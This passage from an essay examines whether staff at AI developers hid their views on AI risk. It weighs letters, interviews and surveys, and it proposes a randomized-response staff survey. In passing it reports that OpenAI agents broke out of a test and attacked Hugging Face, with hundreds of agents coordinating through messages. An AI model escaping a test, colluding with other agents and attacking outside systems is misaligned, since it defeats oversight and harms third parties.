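Kuran's theory could explain this if colleagues had long hidden these views and Coxon's resignation showed them that they were not alone. Alternatively, they may not have been hiding anything and may have become more worried only that summer, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

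Coxon, Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter under their own names, so their concern was already public. Staff had also expressed extreme fears in public before. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Drake Thomas, another named signatory from Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at something like 40 per cent. Thomas had said this by 11 August, four weeks before Coxon resigned.

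In a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 1,489 researchers gave a median estimate of 10 per cent, and an average of 18 per cent, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely weaken humanity. AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, according to Smartmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only about a tenth of the people contacted took part, and they were not a sample of AI developers' staff.

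In September, unlike in July, staff blamed their employers. The July signatories had described companies as trapped by competition, which places little blame on any of them. Coxon accused the companies themselves. Staff had most reason to hide that judgement, because executives had endorsed the letter but were unlikely to endorse an attack on their own conduct. If hidden views came out in September, they were more likely to be about management than about the danger of AI.

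There is also good evidence of new alarm, from people who described changing their minds. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter came out, and Walker Smith, an engineer at Meta, cited it in his comment as a clear warning. Matthew Rahtz of Google wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of testing what AI systems can do. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic found progress much faster than he had expected a year earlier.

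They learned more between the letter and Coxon's resignation. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. A researcher who read this could reasonably have decided that her employer was less careful than she had thought. That would have been a new opinion rather than one she had been hiding.

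The press was also paying more attention. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, linked researchers' worries to both the resignation and the attack. Some of the apparent surge in statements may have been journalists noticing what staff had been posting for weeks. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed. Staff who said the same afterwards were no longer contradicting their chief executives, so their statements are weaker evidence that they had become less afraid to speak.

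The evidence fits a mixture of new alarm about AI and hidden criticism of employers. Estimating how much of each there was would require private answers from the same staff before July and again in September.

### Named testimony and later organising

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, tried to get staff to speak at length under their own names. It published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on its website, frominside.ai. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at at least 10 per cent, which he considers absurdly high.

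In interviews, people can explain their reasons in a way that a signature doesn't allow. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. People who share a fear can therefore make opposite decisions about their jobs, so an observer can't assume that someone who stays is content.

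The 12 interviewees were not meant to be typical. Smartmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety teams were over-represented. Ladish was the only one from Anthropic. Palisade had so far published 12 of the 22 interviews it had recorded. Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon, so it had a reason to look for others who did. Nanda and Mary Phuong, another of the 12, had already signed the July letter by name.

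Later in the autumn some staff organised as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and in November news reports described a rift between researchers and management. A count of the coalition's members would raise the same doubts as the letter's total, including how anyone checked that unnamed members worked where they claimed. Reports of a rift are even harder to weigh, because in a company of thousands a journalist can find a dozen unhappy researchers whether or not most of their colleagues agree with them. A report would be more informative if it covered a specific dispute that left a written record, such as one over a launch the safety team opposed.

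### Staff who think the dangers are exaggerated

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from people who are worried about risk or were willing to sign a letter about it. In July, an engineer who thought the dangers were overblown could express that view only by not signing, which made her look the same as someone who was away.

An employee who thinks fears about AI are exaggerated also has reasons to keep quiet. At Anthropic, the chief executive and several founders have publicly committed to the view that AI could be dangerous. If she calls the fears exaggerated in a meeting, her colleagues may think her careless or ignorant. A false enforcer, who criticises dissenters to hide his own doubts, could just as easily be defending caution as speed. A team is in pluralistic ignorance whether everyone overestimates or underestimates how worried the others are.

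None of the evidence above shows how many such people there are. The commenter at Meta who thought security capabilities were exaggerated is one unnamed person, who signed the letter anyway. Hadfield expressed his milder view under his own name, so at least one person at Anthropic felt able to say that the present pace was not dangerous. In the Movchan survey, nearly one in four respondents thought their company's claims about AI were overstated, and the survey's measure of silence included silence about capability and accuracy. Some of the 82 per cent who stayed silent may therefore have thought AI was weaker than their managers claimed, though Movchan's sample is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

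Some staff could also have a motive to exaggerate the danger, because a company sounds more important if its products might end the world. When Palisade's interviewer raised the possibility that such talk was marketing, Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

Researchers outside the companies do not have this motive, and many of them are less preoccupied with catastrophe. A University College London team asked AI researchers to describe their concerns in their own words. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* summarises 3,718 replies, most of which were about everyday uses of AI rather than extinction. Deliberate misuse tops the team's table of frequent concerns, at only 10.6 per cent.

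This result may be compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median estimate for extinction or something close to it was 10 per cent. AI Impacts asked people to estimate the probability of one outcome, while the London team let them raise whatever came to mind. A researcher who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might still write about fraud because she sees it every week. She could be sincere in both answers, so a difference between two surveys is not in itself a sign that people are hiding something.

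In a smaller survey, researchers sounded frightened or hopeful depending on the question. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, describes an online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in the first nine days of October 2026. About 64 per cent found it at least somewhat plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 29 per cent expected it to be bad. Nearly 40 per cent wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly. By comparison, 72 per cent of Movchan's respondents said they would support a pause in developing AI's capabilities.

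Staff at AI developers differ from these researchers in what they know, how much they earn and why they took the job. People who thought AI extremely dangerous may have avoided such companies, or joined them to make AI safer. Outside surveys can't show which effect is larger, so they are no substitute for asking the staff.

### A survey that would settle more

A better survey would start from a list of everyone who works at the main developers, including contractors. A university team not funded by the companies or campaign groups could pick 1,000 people at random from each of four developers. The team would shuffle sealed envelopes, each containing a single-use code, and each company would then hand one to each person picked. Staff would answer on their own devices, on a site that the company doesn't run.

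The questions should make it equally easy to express worry and scepticism:

- Is your employer developing AI too fast, at about the right speed or too slowly, or don't you know enough to say?
- Out of 100 colleagues, how many would privately answer "too fast", and how many "too slowly"?
- In the past six months, have you kept quiet in a meeting when you thought others were underestimating a danger?
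- In the past six months, have you kept quiet in a meeting when you thought others were exaggerating a danger?
- What would have happened if you had spoken?
- Have you told a manager your answer to the first question?

The second question would reveal pluralistic ignorance, whether staff overestimate or underestimate how many colleagues share a view. The fifth would distinguish people who stay silent out of fear from those who think speaking up is futile. The last gives a rough measure of public preferences without requiring anyone to sign their answers, a requirement that would be hard to justify so soon after the dismissals at OpenAI.

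To find out whether staff hold back even in this survey, the team could add a more sensitive question, "Is your employer taking risks with safety that you think are unjustified?" A random half of respondents would answer it directly. For the other half, the software would use hard garbling, turning a fifth of the "no" answers into "yes".

Suppose 1,600 of the 4,000 people reply, 800 in each half. In the direct half, 240 answer "yes", or 30 per cent. In the garbled half, the record shows 403, or about 50 per cent. The team corrects this for the altered answers:

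(0.504 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.38

The extra protection raised the figure by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. Some staff who answered the direct question were therefore probably hiding their views even from the researchers. For a single company with 400 replies, the interval would run from about −3 to 19, so the team could not tell whether staff at one developer were more guarded than at another. The team would need about 1,600 replies from each company to match the precision of the combined result.

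The team should use the same method to ask the opposite question, "Does your employer exaggerate the dangers of AI?" If garbling raised the "yes" answers to this question too, sceptics would also be hiding their views.

At a response rate of 40 per cent, the views of the 60 per cent who didn't respond could still overturn any of these findings. The team should therefore use separate postcards, as Murdoch and colleagues did, and follow up a random sample of the people who don't return one. It should also publish results for each company on a date fixed in advance.

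Repeating the survey every six months would help explain another event like the one in September. The table shows two invented patterns, before and after an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

| What happened | Privately think development is too fast | Have told a manager so |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden views came out | 40%, then 40% | 10%, then 25% |
| People became more worried | 20%, then 40% | 10%, then 20% |

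In the first case, opinion has not changed, but more people are voicing it. In the second, twice as many people are worried, and the share who tell a manager is still half. A reporter who counted public statements would see about the same increase in both.

The developers would have to cooperate, and they might refuse because they fear leaks or what the answers would show. If they refused, the team could build its own list of staff from professional profiles and the author lists of research papers, and check each person's employment through a work email address. This would miss many contractors and people with a low profile online, who may be among the most guarded staff. The survey would also be confidential rather than anonymous, because the team would know who had taken part.
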